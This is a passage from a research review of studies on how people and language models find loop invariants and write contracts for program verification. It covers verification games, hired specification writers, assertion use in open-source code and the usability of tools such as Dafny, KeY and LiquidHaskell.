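| Further programs proved by pooling players' invariants | 2 | 0 |
| Average time | 42.4 minutes | 48.7 minutes |

The 11 programs include all four that InvGame's players had failed to prove. But players of the trace version also proved three of those four, and their pooled invariants proved the fourth. The trace version and InvGame are nearly the same game, yet they gave different results on six of the ten programs they shared. With so few players, whether people can prove a particular program evidently depends a good deal on who plays. Only seven players of the code version attempted the one program that its players failed to prove, and a single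 InvGame player had solved it.

Walter and colleagues' main statistic is the share of players who proved a level among those who loaded it. This share was clearly higher in the code version (p < 0.001), and on the eight levels where a simple ratio makes sense, it was on average more than twice as high. However, the calculation excludes everyone who had not completed at least one level, and this requirement differed greatly between the versions. Trace players could meet it with six expressions of the kind described above, while code players had to prove a guarantee. Only 16.4 percent of consenting players of the code version completed any level, even though a video shows the solution to the tutorial level step by step.

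The researchers suspect that many recruits just wanted quick money. That would explain why people dropped out of both versions, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between them, since random assignment should have spread such people about evenly. Among the players who did load a level, roughly a third completed one in the code version and two thirds in the trace version, so showing code probably drove some people away.

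In the exit survey, players who stayed with the code version reported more programming skill than those who stayed with the trace version. When Walter and colleagues compared players with the same reported skill, the code version still did better among intermediate, advanced and professional programmers, but they found no significant difference among novices. This comparison deals with only part of the problem, because people who persist with a difficult game may also be more patient or more interested than others with the same experience.

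The number of programs proved is a safer comparison, because leaving out players who completed nothing can't change the total. However, the odds of assignment were adjusted, which may have given one version more players. I therefore think the 11 proofs are good evidence that some programmers without verification training can find invariants when the feedback is good, but poor evidence of how many can. Undergraduates may be better at it than the average recruit, since several solved every level in under an hour in informal trials.

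### Hiring people to write specifications

Schiller and Ernst (2012), in *Reducing the Barriers to Writing Verified Specifications*, had already tried paying non-specialists. They hired 18 freelance programmers through an online marketplace, at $6 to $22 an hour, to write the contracts for a small program that stores items in a stack. The contracts had to let a checker prove that the program and its test client would never fail with an unexpected error. A contract for adding an item to a queue, for example, might require that the item exists and guarantee that the size will grow by one. The stack needed 23 such annotations, and 14 of the programmers finished the job.

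Eight of the 14 participants worked in VeriWeb, a web tool that breaks the job into small questions about one routine at a time. It offers suggested conditions and, when a recorded run contradicts a condition, shows the values that contradict it. The other six used the same checker, with the same suggestions, inside Eclipse, an ordinary programming environment. All but one of the 14 got at least one question wrong on their first attempt at a quiz about the tutorial.

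On average the VeriWeb workers finished sooner and cost less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Leaving out one Eclipse worker, who had 14 years of experience and charged $9 an hour, makes both differences significant. Schiller and Ernst report the results with and without this worker. The results that include the worker are the ones to believe, since experience and a low rate are not reasons to drop someone from a study about cost.

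Eclipse, unlike VeriWeb, let workers add conditions that a recorded run contradicted, and its six workers wrote 26, 13, 9, 9, 3 and 1 of these false conditions. Half lasted no more than about two minutes, but the mean was 34 minutes, so a few must have lasted for hours. The person who wrote 26 took the longest to finish. Schiller and Ernst consider false preconditions especially harmful because workers then pass them on to every routine that calls the affected one.

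In a small follow-up, two pairs of undergraduates worked together on a similar task. One student tried to get rid of an error by making preconditions stronger and stronger, until the tool crashed. A strong enough precondition makes any routine provably safe, because it forbids the calls that would cause trouble. At the extreme, it forbids every call, so the routine is provably safe but nobody may use it.

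Schiller and Ernst also offered the work on Mechanical Turk, at 15 to 35 cents a question. Fewer than ten people accepted in three days, and none answered more than five questions.

### People proposed and the machine judged

In both games, a wrong idea only wasted a little of the player's time, because the engine or solver would not base a proof on it. Walter and colleagues point out that even an artificial player whose suggestions were mostly useless could contribute to proofs if it was occasionally right. By contrast, a reviewer who approves a single bad invariant may let a dangerous plan through.

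The games are evidence that people with no training in verification can think of the right invariants, but hardly any evidence that they can tell when an invariant is right. Players never had to decide whether an invariant was true or inductive, or whether they had enough invariants. In InvGame they did not know there was anything to decide. The closest measure of unaided judgment comes from the six Eclipse workers, who each wrote at least one condition that an existing test run could refute, even though they had a checker to help them.

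The designers supplied the guarantee, so no one had to ask whether it was the right property either. VeriWeb's workers wrote specifications themselves, but the checker could only establish that these were enough to rule out unexpected errors. Schiller and Ernst note, much as Lahiri does, that the program's designers have to judge whether the specifications are the intended ones.

### What language models can now find

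Players' advantage over automated tools did not last long. In 2021 Walter and colleagues mentioned GACAL, a program by Quiring and Manolios that outperforms most people at the code version of the game. Language models have since gone much further.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) cites an early experiment in which GPT-3.5, given a basic prompt and 15 attempts, found correct invariants for 50.5 percent of 106 C programs. The paper's own system found correct loop invariants for all 110 of its Dafny test programs, which include arrays and nested loops. Bharti and Jalote (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, combined OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini family of models with a solver that returned counterexamples. Their system solved all 133 tasks in a standard collection of C programs, where the previous best was 107, and needed only one or two proposals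 for each task.

The programs most like those in the games multiply variables together, and such programs have always been hard for automated tools. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, tested models on 50 programs with this non-linear arithmetic, and the best model solved 47 in at least one of five runs. On a set of 460 programs, GPT-4.1 solved 445. It was right on the first attempt in 55 percent of all runs, and it succeeded in 93 percent with feedback.

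Their feedback differs from the games'. When an invariant fails, the model has to write out its argument for why the invariant should work, and a solver checks each step. In one example the model left out the upper bound on a loop counter j, as students often do. When it was told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it proposed the final result as an invariant, as some students had done. When it was shown that j > m does not imply j = m + 1, it added the missing bound. With GPT-4.1 this method solved 45 of the 50 non-linear programs, while two systems that use counterexamples solved 25 and 42. The systems differ in other respects, so it isn't certain how much of the gain comes from the feedback.

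Larger programs are harder. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 866 programs from a software verification competition, and a verifier confirmed GPT-5.2's invariants for 710 of them. Given 500 seconds, the verifier could prove all but one of those 710 without help, so a fairer counterpart to InvGame's 14 programs is a separate set, none of which the verifier could prove alone within ten minutes. With GPT-5.2's invariants, it proved 24 of those.

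Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Seven of the invariants were wrong, 19 repeated the assertion to be proved, four nearly repeated it, and nine were trivial, such as a simple bound. Like the stronger students, the models usually wrote true invariants that did not help the verifier enough.

Models small enough to run on an ordinary computer now have some of this ability. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) damaged correct invariants, for instance by dropping a bound or adding the loop's own condition, and trained two small models to repair them from the verifier's error messages. On 472 Dafny programs, one model's first-attempt success rate rose from 8.1 to 50.8 percent and the other's from 9.3 to 53.6 percent.

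*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs of well-known difficult algorithms, including Edmonds' method for pairing the points of a graph. The proofs depend on complicated invariants, and some run to almost ten thousand lines. Only one of the algorithms attempted remained unfinished, and work on it had reached 16,658 lines. No player of an online game ever faced a problem of that size, and a reviewer could not realistically read all the invariants in such a proof, let alone think of them.

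## What contracts and assertions programmers write in practice

The students, players and freelancers in the earlier studies wrote invariants because they were asked to. Public code archives show what programmers write unprompted. In 1949, Alan Turing recommended that programmers supply "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", to make the program easier to check. Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues quote him in the slides for *Contracts in the Wild* (2017), their study of how far Java programmers follow this advice.

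An assertion is a condition written into code that the program checks as it runs. A contract consists of a routine's precondition and postcondition, along with any invariant of its class. A class bundles data with the routines that work on it. Its invariant must hold when the program creates an object of the class, and before and after every public routine call. Each public routine must therefore preserve the class invariant, just as a loop body must preserve a loop invariant.

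### Checks on one variable and relations between several

The simplest condition is a null check, which confirms that a variable refers to something. A range check limits the value of one variable. For example, a routine for binomial probabilities in the Java library colt takes a number of successes k, a number of trials n and a probability p, and stops with an error if p is below 0 or above 1. It also stops if k is negative or n is smaller than k. The last comparison involves two variables, but anyone who knows that successes can't outnumber trials can judge it without reading the rest of the program.

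An assertion in the database MySQL is much harder to judge. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues (2015), in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, describe the bug behind it. A routine that needed three bytes from a network buffer could actually read four, and the fourth could lie beyond the buffer's end. A developer made the buffer one byte longer and added this condition, slightly simplified here:

```
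where_b + NET_HEADER_SIZE + 4
    <= max_packet + NET_HEADER_SIZE + COMP_HEADER_SIZE + 1
```

The left side is the position where the four bytes end, and the right side is the size of the buffer. The developer noted in a comment that the right side must match the size that another routine, net_realloc, allocates, so a reviewer has to read net_realloc too. If someone later shrank the buffer there without updating the assertion, the assertion could pass while the program read memory outside the buffer.

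Even specialists can get a simple class invariant wrong. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) illustrates contracts with a made-up class of about twenty lines that stores measurements in a list called data. The invariant first requires that data is not null, and the second version adds that data is not empty. Every routine preserves this, but the class starts with a newly created list, which would normally be empty, so the invariant is false from the beginning. The mistake does not affect the study's findings. The students who proposed #Q = P o Q made the same kind of error.

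### How much code carries conditions

Estler and colleagues studied how programmers use contracts in open-source projects written in Eiffel, which has contracts built in, in C# with Microsoft's Code Contracts library, and in Java with JML, a notation for writing contracts as comments. They kept projects with at least 30 revisions and contracts on at least 5 percent of their elements. Of the 44 projects that officially used JML, only six qualified.

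Casalnuovo and colleagues instead started with the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and dropped the 31 to which programmers had added fewer than ten assertions. Dietrich and colleagues studied the Java programs that other projects on a large public repository reuse most. *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) examined C# projects that use Code Contracts.

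| Code | Share with conditions |
|---|---|
| 21 Eiffel, C# and Java projects that use contracts | at least 35% of public routines in 14 of the 21 |
| 90 C# projects that use Code Contracts | one condition per 80 lines |
| 69 popular C and C++ projects | 7.6% of functions |
| 176 popular Java programs | about 2 conditions per 100 methods in the median program |

The units differ, but how the programs were selected probably explains most of the gap between the first row and the last two. Several of the 21 projects are verification tools, written by programmers who believe in specifications. The Java programs were not selected for this belief. Of these, 16 had no conditions of any kind, and several of the 52 that used Java's assertions had only one.

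### What the conditions say

Of the 43,823 conditions in the C# projects, 73 percent only check that some data is present, for example that a value is not null or a string is not blank. Among the postconditions, 18 percent repeat a line of the routine, such as the expression it returns, so they can't expose a mistake in that line.

Estler and colleagues also found that null checks dominate. Preconditions and postconditions almost never included conditions about "every" or "some" element of a collection, and only five projects used such conditions in class invariants, in at most 10 percent of cases. These experienced programmers rarely wrote invariants like isSorted = sorted(A, 0, k), which beginners had to write in Mannila's course.

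Assertions inside C and C++ code may be somewhat richer. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 changes to MySQL and Linux that added assertions and that the researchers' software had marked as bug fixes. In 48 of them, the assertion supported the fix. Of these assertions, 23 checked the state of the system (such as whether a transaction had restarted), 19 compared a value with zero or null, and only six checked bounds or ranges.

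Class invariants are the rarest of the three parts of a contract. The first row of the next table comes from Patrice Chalin's earlier count of contract lines, which Dietrich and colleagues summarise.

| Code | Preconditions | Postconditions | Class invariants | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 Eiffel projects | 50% | 40% | 7% | 3% |
| 90 C# projects | 68% | 26% | 6% | none |
| 176 Java programs, latest versions | 87% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 12% |

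Chalin counted loop invariants as well, but the other categories already add up to about 100 percent, so there can have been very few.

The Java row exaggerates the lead of preconditions, because Dietrich and colleagues had to classify conditions by the construct that expresses them. They count certain errors as failed preconditions wherever they occur in a routine. One such check, in the data-processing system Hadoop, comes after several lines of calculation, and they concede that it could count as a class invariant. About 3,000 of the 23,000 preconditions belong to routines that always raise an error because the class does not support the operation. Dietrich and colleagues left ordinary assertions unclassified, but even if all of those were class invariants, the share of class invariants would still be below 13 percent.

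Counting conditions also understates class invariants, because a single one covers every public routine of its class. Class invariants look more common when measured by the share of classes that have one. In nine of Estler and colleagues' 21 projects, at least a third of the classes had an invariant, although in ten others no more than 12 percent did. When programmers wrote class invariants, they usually gave them more clauses than they gave preconditions or postconditions.

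Many of those clauses specify little. In most of the C# projects, at least 97 percent of class invariants include a null check. Schiller and colleagues looked closely at one of these projects, QuickGraph, a library of data structures. Most of its invariants require that something exists or that a count is not negative. Its developer also wrote more precise invariants for two of the structures, but the standard build omits them because they take too long to check.

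Professional programmers therefore get a lot of practice with conditions on one variable but very little with the kind of invariant that a safety proof needs. A reviewer with twenty years of programming experience may have written hundreds of null checks but never an invariant that relates three variables.

### How conditions change over time

In most of the projects Estler and colleagues studied, the share of routines with contracts stayed fairly constant after the early design work. Programmers changed the body of a routine far more often than its contract. Dietrich and colleagues found that the median number of conditions per method also changed little, from 0.021 in the first versions of programs to 0.023 in the last, although the median program grew by 68.5 percent.

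Estler and colleagues infer from this stability that most of the contracts are correct, though incomplete. Programs check these contracts at run time, so a contract that no longer matched the code would soon cause visible errors. But a condition that requires very little will also remain true after almost any change to the code. Since these contracts mostly check for null, their stability is weak evidence that programmers had chosen the right conditions.

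Assertions are less stable than contracts. According to Casalnuovo and colleagues, programmers later deleted or modified about 65 percent of the assertions they had added. This may be because assertions are usually inside a routine's body and change with it, while contracts describe what other code can expect from the routine.

Estler and colleagues found that programmers strengthened conditions somewhat more often than they weakened them, but Dietrich and colleagues counted 12,675 weakened preconditions and 2,777 strengthened ones between successive releases of the Java programs. However, Dietrich and colleagues' software counts any removed precondition as weakened, and in at least two projects the programmers had only moved their checks into their own library, which the software did not recognise.

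Strengthening a precondition or weakening a postcondition can break programs that relied on the old one. For example, the developers of the Java logging library slf4j once guaranteed that a certain routine would never return null, but dropped the guarantee in version 1.7.9, a minor update that was supposed to be safe to install. The newest study of this kind, *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications* (2024), extends Dietrich and colleagues' software and applies it to 1,767 Android apps in Java and 623 in Kotlin. It also reports potentially unsafe changes to contracts as apps evolve, and concludes that the apps' specifications are not stable. So someone reviewing a later version of a plan can't assume that the conditions approved earlier still apply.

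### Contracts that programmers and machines miss

Comparing programmers' contracts with ones that a machine infers can show what programmers leave out. Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and others, records the values of variables while a program runs and keeps the conditions that fit every recorded value. It works from the same kind of evidence as the players of InvGame.

Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, applied Daikon to 25 Eiffel classes, some from widely used libraries and some written by students. Daikon produced more than 19,500 conditions, about a third of which were incorrect or irrelevant. It produced about five times as many relevant conditions as the programmers had written, but found only about 60 percent of the programmers' own.

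The programmers' contracts were also an imperfect standard. Polikarpova and colleagues describe contracts written by Eiffel programmers as "generally partial and occasionally incorrect", and a few false ones in published libraries later became well known. Meyer (2009) hints at the result in *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines*, where he remarks that people and machines are good at different things.

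Schiller and colleagues, who include Ernst, dispute the figure of one third. They say that most of the uninteresting conditions came from the software that fed Eiffel programs to Daikon. It did not specify which variables were comparable, for example, so Daikon could relate a person's age to a bank account number. In an earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst, less than 10 percent of inferred conditions were incorrect on average. The two figures are compatible, because that study counted only incorrect conditions, while Polikarpova and colleagues also counted irrelevant ones.

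The main source of false conditions is that Daikon infers them only from the runs it is given, and better input does not remove this problem. Schiller and colleagues ran a news reader called Mishra Reader with one username and one password, and Daikon inferred that such values were constants. InvGame's players made the same mistake when they typed n = 6.

In their comparison, Daikon also found more postconditions than preconditions in four C# projects, so a shortage of postconditions does not explain why the programmers preferred to write preconditions. The programmers seldom stated how a routine changes the data, or that one fact holds whenever another does. In Sando, a code search tool, Daikon inferred that an index is unusable exactly when the program has disposed of it. This relation between two variables would help a reader, but the developers had not written it down.

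Daikon could not propose conditions that call a helper routine with arguments, though QuickGraph's developer used such conditions to state properties of graph algorithms. In *Inferring Better Contracts*, Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011) complain that inferred contracts tend to be the simple ones that programmers already find easy to write. Their tool starts from programmers' simple contracts and infers more sophisticated ones.

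### Do assertions reduce defects?

Casalnuovo and colleagues first reported that functions with more assertions tend to have fewer bugs. Each additional assertion was associated with about 8 percent lower odds that a function had ever needed a bug fix, after controlling for the function's size and number of developers.

The result did not hold when the same researchers repeated the study. They had originally matched changes to functions using the heading that the version-control program git prints above each change. When a programmer adds a new function, this heading names the function above it, so they had assigned assertions and bugs to the wrong functions. In *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues used better software and improved their method of identifying bug fixes. Each assertion was now associated with about 3 percent higher odds of a bug.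 With so many functions the link was statistically significant, but it explained far less than 1 percent of the variation, and they concluded that there was no evidence of an effect.

*Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* (2021) sets out to test the original finding on two telecommunications systems. It presents that finding as the earlier study's result, although Dietrich and colleagues had reported a correction reversing it four years earlier.

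Even a strong correlation between assertions and defects would not show whether assertions reduce defects. Programmers often add an assertion while fixing a bug, as in MySQL, and the fix then counts as a defect in the same function. In the corrected data, about 22 percent of the changes that added assertions were bug fixes. Assertions also expose hidden errors, so a function with many of them may have more recorded bugs without having more actual ones. Assertions could also look better than they are, because people who add them to a function tend to have made more of the earlier changes to it, and a programmer who knows a function well may make fewer mistakes in it anyway.

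Experiments avoid some of these problems. Casalnuovo and colleagues cite one in which researchers planted errors in Java programs. Java's built-in run-time checks caught 11 percent of the errors, and JML assertions caught 53 percent of those the built-in checks missed. This is good evidence that assertions can detect errors, but it does not show that writing them leads programmers to make fewer errors, or that typical assertions, most of which are much weaker, would detect as many.

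### Lack of skill or lack of payoff

Programmers may write few strong conditions because they can't, or because it isn't worth the effort. Bertrand Meyer, who designed Eiffel, rejects the first explanation. In his account of his group's research, *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), he dismisses the idea that "real programmers don't write contracts" and cites Chalin's count as proof that they do when they have a notation and a method. Meyer isn't neutral, and people who choose Eiffel may already like contracts. Still, the 40 percent share of postconditions in Eiffel code shows that ordinary projects can contain many of them.

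The code of the verifier Dafny is better evidence against lack of skill as the explanation, because its developers certainly know how to write contracts. The share of their own routines with preconditions was 39 percentage points higher than the share with postconditions. They also wrote almost no conditions about "every" or "some" element, although they built Dafny to check such conditions in other people's programs.

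A precondition has immediate benefits. It reduces the number of cases a routine must handle, and when it fails, the error message points to the caller. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that this appeals to library developers, who deal with unknown users and their bug reports, and that ordinary tests already check much of what postconditions would. Of the four C# projects that Schiller and colleagues studied closely, only one regularly used the automatic checker that comes with Code Contracts. Programmers rarely write conditions stating what a routine leaves unchanged, but this project's developer did because the checker needs them. The checker could not analyze individual elements of a collection, so programmers had little reason to write conditions about them. Schiller and colleagues admit that people who like such tools may also like writing contracts.

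Skill still matters in some cases. The Sando developer who was interviewed did not know that the automatic checker existed. Archives contain only what programmers wrote, so we can't tell from them whether a programmer saw no point in a strong invariant or tried to find one and gave up.

Schiller and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations. They gave one developer from Mishra Reader and one from Sando a list of conditions that Daikon had inferred for their own code, and the developers could insert any of them with a click. The Mishra Reader developer inserted 13, of which 11 were null checks. The Sando developer inserted 35, of which 30 only checked that data was present and one was false. The Mishra Reader developer left out valid conditions to avoid slowing the program and cluttering the code, and still left them out after hearing that the checks could be switched off.

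The two developers may have chosen mostly null checks because these are the easiest to judge. The Mishra Reader developer found it hard to tell whether conditions on an object's variables were true, and had to go back and read the whole class. A shortage of ideas can't explain the choice, since neither developer had to invent anything.

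## Where users of verification tools get stuck

Programmers who use a verification tool need to write more than null checks, because most proofs about loops fail without a strong invariant. Their difficulties show which parts of the work stay hard even when a machine checks every step.

### From a contract to a proof

The user first states a contract, for example that a routine takes a non-empty array and returns the position of its largest element. The user then writes the code, adds an invariant to each loop and runs the tool. KeY works this way for Java, Verus for Rust, and Dafny for its own language. The tool turns the code and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. For a loop invariant, the formulas cover the entry, each pass and the end of the loop, as in the multiplication example. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive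 Inference* (2026) explains this for Dafny.

If the solver proves every formula, the user is done. Otherwise the tool marks what it could not prove, and the user has to work out why. Jain, Barke and colleagues explain in *What's in a Proof?* (2025) that Verus uses its solver to look for values that satisfy the precondition but make the postcondition fail. If the solver finds some, either the code has a bug or the solver needs more hints.

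According to *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (2025), when verification fails, Dafny users typically insert the placeholder "assume false" at the point of failure. The error disappears because anything follows from a false assumption. They then replace the placeholder step by step with a real argument. The facts they need may be scattered through the program, some in a loop invariant and others in a class invariant.

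### One error message with several causes

The following program looks for the largest element of an array A with n elements. It keeps the position of the largest element so far in j and its value in m.

```
j := 0
m := A[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if A[i] > m:
        m := A[i]
        j := i
    i := i + 1
```

The guarantee is that A[j] is at least as large as every element of A. Suppose the user writes the invariant "A[j] >= A[k] for every k below i", with bounds that keep i and j in range. The tool reports that it can't prove the loop preserves the invariant.

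In this case the invariant is true but too weak. Let A be (5, 3), with i = 1, j = 0 and m = 1. The invariant holds, but the next pass sets j to 1 because 3 is larger than m. A[j] is now 3, which is less than 5, so the invariant fails. The program never reaches this first state, because m always equals A[j], but the user has not included that fact in the invariant. Adding m = A[j] completes the proof.

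Suppose the programmer forgot the line m := A[i], so m keeps the value of A[0]. Given the array (2, 5, 3), the program sets j to the position of the 5. It then compares 3 with m, which is still 2, and moves j to the position of the 3, which is wrong. With the same invariant as before, the user gets the same message, but this time the error is in the code.

The message can also appear when the code is right but the invariant is false. If the user writes "A[j] > A[k] for every k below i other than j", the statement holds on entry to the loop because there is no other k yet. On the array (4, 4), it fails after one pass because the two elements are equal.

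If the tool showed the state with A = (5, 3) and m = 1, a user who didn't notice that m should be 5 would take it as evidence of a bug.

Sometimes the code and the invariant are both adequate and the solver still fails. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) reports that Dafny users often have to prove seemingly trivial facts because of the solver's limitations. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), the version that passes includes a line stating that an array equals its own slice from beginning to end. The solver can also run out of time, and *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that the user may then not learn which formula needs work.

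### Students who rewrote correct programs

Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, watched what people do with such failures. Ten students from a software quality course in Braunschweig, Germany, most of whom had also programmed in industry, each solved two problems: finding the position of an array's largest element, and computing a quotient and remainder without division. The researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions and allowed 30 minutes for each problem.

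Each student worked on one problem in KeY, writing a whole program and then verifying it, and on the other in CorC, a graphical editor for building a program step by step from its specification. In CorC, the user replaces a placeholder with a loop or an assignment, states what must hold before and after it, and can have KeY check that piece separately. The researchers saved the program each time a student ran the verifier, which gave them 347 versions to examine.

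| Final programs, out of 10 with each tool | KeY | CorC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 8 | 4 |
| Loop invariants and intermediate conditions without defects | 2 | 3 |
| Verified | 2 | 3 |

The KeY users were evidently much better at writing the program than its invariant. Six of them had correct code the first time they ran the verifier, but nobody's proof succeeded on the first attempt, because the invariants were false or too weak. Some left out a bound on a variable. One student using CorC overlooked that the largest value can occur twice in an array, as in the example with (4, 4), and needed 14 steps to correct the invariant.

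Many students responded to a failed proof by changing the code. One KeY user started with a correct program for the largest element and switched several times between reading the array forwards and backwards. These changes could not help, because the invariant never specified which elements the loop had already examined. Runge and colleagues report that one author changed a correct program as many as ten times, each time producing another correct program, without finding a sufficient invariant.

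A faulty invariant can also lead a user to make a program worse. One student using CorC forgot to decrease a loop variable, then fixed the mistake. The proof failed again because the invariant was still wrong. The student then moved the decrease elsewhere, and the final program contained a path on which the variable never decreased.

The study had only ten students and two short problems, so the percentages mean little, and the students might have completed more proofs with more time. But the saved versions show directly that some students could not tell from a failed proof whether to fix the code or the invariant. They also show that correcting the invariant helped, because students often found bugs in their code soon afterward.

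### Experts and regular users

Experts do the same kind of work, but they are better at it. Jain and colleagues recorded eight specialists at Microsoft Research, four using Verus and four using F\*, another language for writing code together with proofs. Six of the eight maintain or helped design the language they used. The Verus users received finished, correct code, so they only had to specify and prove it.

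The experts still spent about 60 percent of their time on proof, which for these tasks meant writing loop invariants. Proving a program that subtracts the smallest value in a list from the largest took an average of 19 minutes, and proving one that checks whether one list occurs inside another took 35 minutes. Two of the eight attempts with Verus failed. Working without their usual tools may have slowed the experts down, but an experienced programmer could code these programs in a few minutes.

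To find the source of a failure, Verus users often commented out parts of the code and specification so they could work on one piece of the proof at a time. Across both languages, the experts who drafted the specification early and ran the verifier sparingly finished faster and succeeded more often. Working this way may help, but the experts chose their own strategies, and those who already saw the solution may have been more able to plan.

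Jain and colleagues also cite two studies of people using proof assistants. In a month-long study of Coq users, more than 75 percent of proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications. Shi and colleagues observed 30 users of Lean and Rocq (the new name for Coq) and found that they also develop proofs through repeated feedback from the tool.

One survey suggests that invariants are less of an obstacle than other evidence implies. In *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025) surveyed 31 users of tools such as Dafny and Frama-C, 13 of whom had more than three years' experience. Twenty of the 31 (64.5 percent) had trouble designing a proof strategy that the tool would accept, but most did not report trouble finding or expressing loop invariants. Among the Stack Overflow questions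 the researchers also examined, nine were from people who did not know how to start a proof, and only five were about invariants.

These answers don't show that invariants are easy, because the survey recorded opinions and did not observe anyone at work. Someone whose invariant is too weak may well describe the problem as an unfinished proof strategy, since people don't always realize that the invariant is at fault. Runge's students, for example, kept changing their programs when only the invariant was wrong. The difference between the ratings for invariants and proof strategies was also not statistically significant.

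### Difficulties of notation and difficulties of reasoning

Liquid types add a logical condition to an ordinary type, so that a routine can, for example, accept only whole numbers greater than zero. In *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, Gamboa, Reese and colleagues (2025) observed and interviewed 19 programmers, 13 of whom worked in industry. Twelve were new to LiquidHaskell, the tool in the study, and seven had used it before, mostly in academic projects.

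Some difficulties came from syntax and error messages and had little to do with logic. Six newcomers typed round brackets where the tool expected curly ones. The error message pointed to a minus sign and mentioned "bareTyArgP", an internal name that meant nothing to them. All seven experienced users also complained about error messages. One described getting a message like "5 is not less than 4", which is true but doesn't explain what is wrong with the program.

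Even perfect error messages would not have prevented some difficulties. When asked to specify a routine that removes one element from a queue, a newcomer wrote that the queue must become shorter. A better postcondition is that the queue becomes shorter by exactly one, since a routine that emptied the queue would also satisfy the weaker version. Several newcomers wrote such weak postconditions and noticed only when they saw the solutions. One newcomer understood the danger and, after each successful check, went back to see whether the specification was too permissive.

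An experienced user once added a helper function to a specification and found that every property in the program then passed. The function had made the assumptions contradictory, which had the same effect as "assume false". The tool gave no warning here or in the queue example. Users who get a bad error message at least know they are stuck, but a specification that is too weak or contradictory can look like success.

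The study provides less evidence about inventing invariants, because the researchers gave the newcomers most of the properties they needed. The researchers originally included an exercise in finding a complex invariant, but removed it after people in trial sessions struggled with it for more than 30 minutes.

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch who had some knowledge of formal methods. Formal notation was at least slightly hard for 44 percent of them and at least slightly easy for 34 percent. Finding inconsistent specifications was at least slightly hard for 73 percent. Even among the 11 engineers who rated themselves as experts, seven found it hard to understand what made specifications inconsistent.

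According to one systems engineer, anyone can see that x < 10 contradicts x > 20, but the contradiction is already hard to find if the second condition is about y and a link between x and y appears somewhere else. Neither version requires difficult notation. The ratings are self-reported, but they suggest that learning to read the symbols would solve only part of the problem.

The two kinds of difficulty can be hard to separate, because people may misread a formula without knowing it. A safety engineer with expert knowledge said of formulas about events over time, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean". People who make this mistake presumably wouldn't report difficulty with notation in a survey.

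### Feedback that helps and feedback that people prefer

In Oliveira and colleagues' survey, 83.9 percent of respondents agreed that tools should supplement error messages with readable counterexamples. The survey did not test whether this would improve proofs, and the researchers remark that counterexamples did not always seem helpful in the material they had analysed.

Most of Runge and colleagues' students thought CorC was better than KeY for avoiding or fixing defects, because it ties each failure to a particular statement. But they fixed about the same share of the defects in their code with both tools (12 of 15 with CorC and three of four with KeY, leaving out one program that was entirely wrong), and they produced fewer correct programs with CorC. CorC's unfamiliar editor may have hidden a real advantage, but so far the evidence shows only that people like this kind of feedback.

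Kaleeswaran and colleagues tested the engineers' performance as well as asking their opinions. Thirteen of the Bosch engineers first examined a fault in the design of an airbag system. They worked from the output of a model checker, a tool that searches a model of a system for runs that violate a property. Such a run starts from an initial state of the model, unlike the state with A = (5, 3), so the engineers did not have to check whether the model could reach the failure, but they had to find its cause in a long formula and a list of variable values.

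The engineers then watched a video about a new kind of explanation and used one such explanation to examine a fault in an electronic power steering system. The explanation names the components whose specifications conflict, restates those specifications in near-English, and highlights the step where a variable has the wrong value.

| Correct answers, out of 13 engineers | Model checker's output (airbag) | Explanation (power steering) |
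|---|---|---|
| Both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| All inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
| How to fix it | 4 | 9 |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because the explanation lists the components and specifications that the engineers had to name. The last two are stronger, especially since most engineers found the steering system difficult and the airbag system easy. However, the engineers had already practised on the airbag system, and there was no control group that read the model checker's output both times, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

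All 13 engineers agreed that the explanation made them more confident that they understood the inconsistency, but four did not give a correct fix. Confidence after reading a clear explanation is therefore a poor substitute for checking what a reviewer has understood.

Some feedback that seems helpful in theory can mislead people. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) tested several kinds of feedback with Alloy, a model finder, which searches for examples or counterexamples that fit a specification. Students at Brown University had specified a method for reclaiming computer memory that fails when memory cells refer to one another in a circle, and they had to add a condition that rules out such circles. The researchers showed 35 students only the smallest possible counterexamples and the other 25 only the largest.

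In the first group, 28 of the 35 students gave up on the small counterexamples and went back to Alloy's ordinary output. Of the seven who continued, three found the right condition and three excluded only cells that refer to themselves, which is the smallest kind of circle. Ten students gave up on the large counterexamples, and only two of the remaining 15 found the right condition. Too many students dropped out to compare the two success rates, but the wrong answers suggest that people who repair an invariant from a counterexample may exclude only the case they were shown and miss the general problem.

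Danas and colleagues also tested unsatisfiable cores. When no example fits a specification, a core is a part of the specification that is contradictory by itself. If the search was meant to verify a property, the core shows which parts of the specification were enough to prove it, and an unexpectedly small core can be a sign that the property is wrong. A reviewer might therefore use a core to notice a guarantee like res >= 0, which is true for reasons that have little to do with multiplication.

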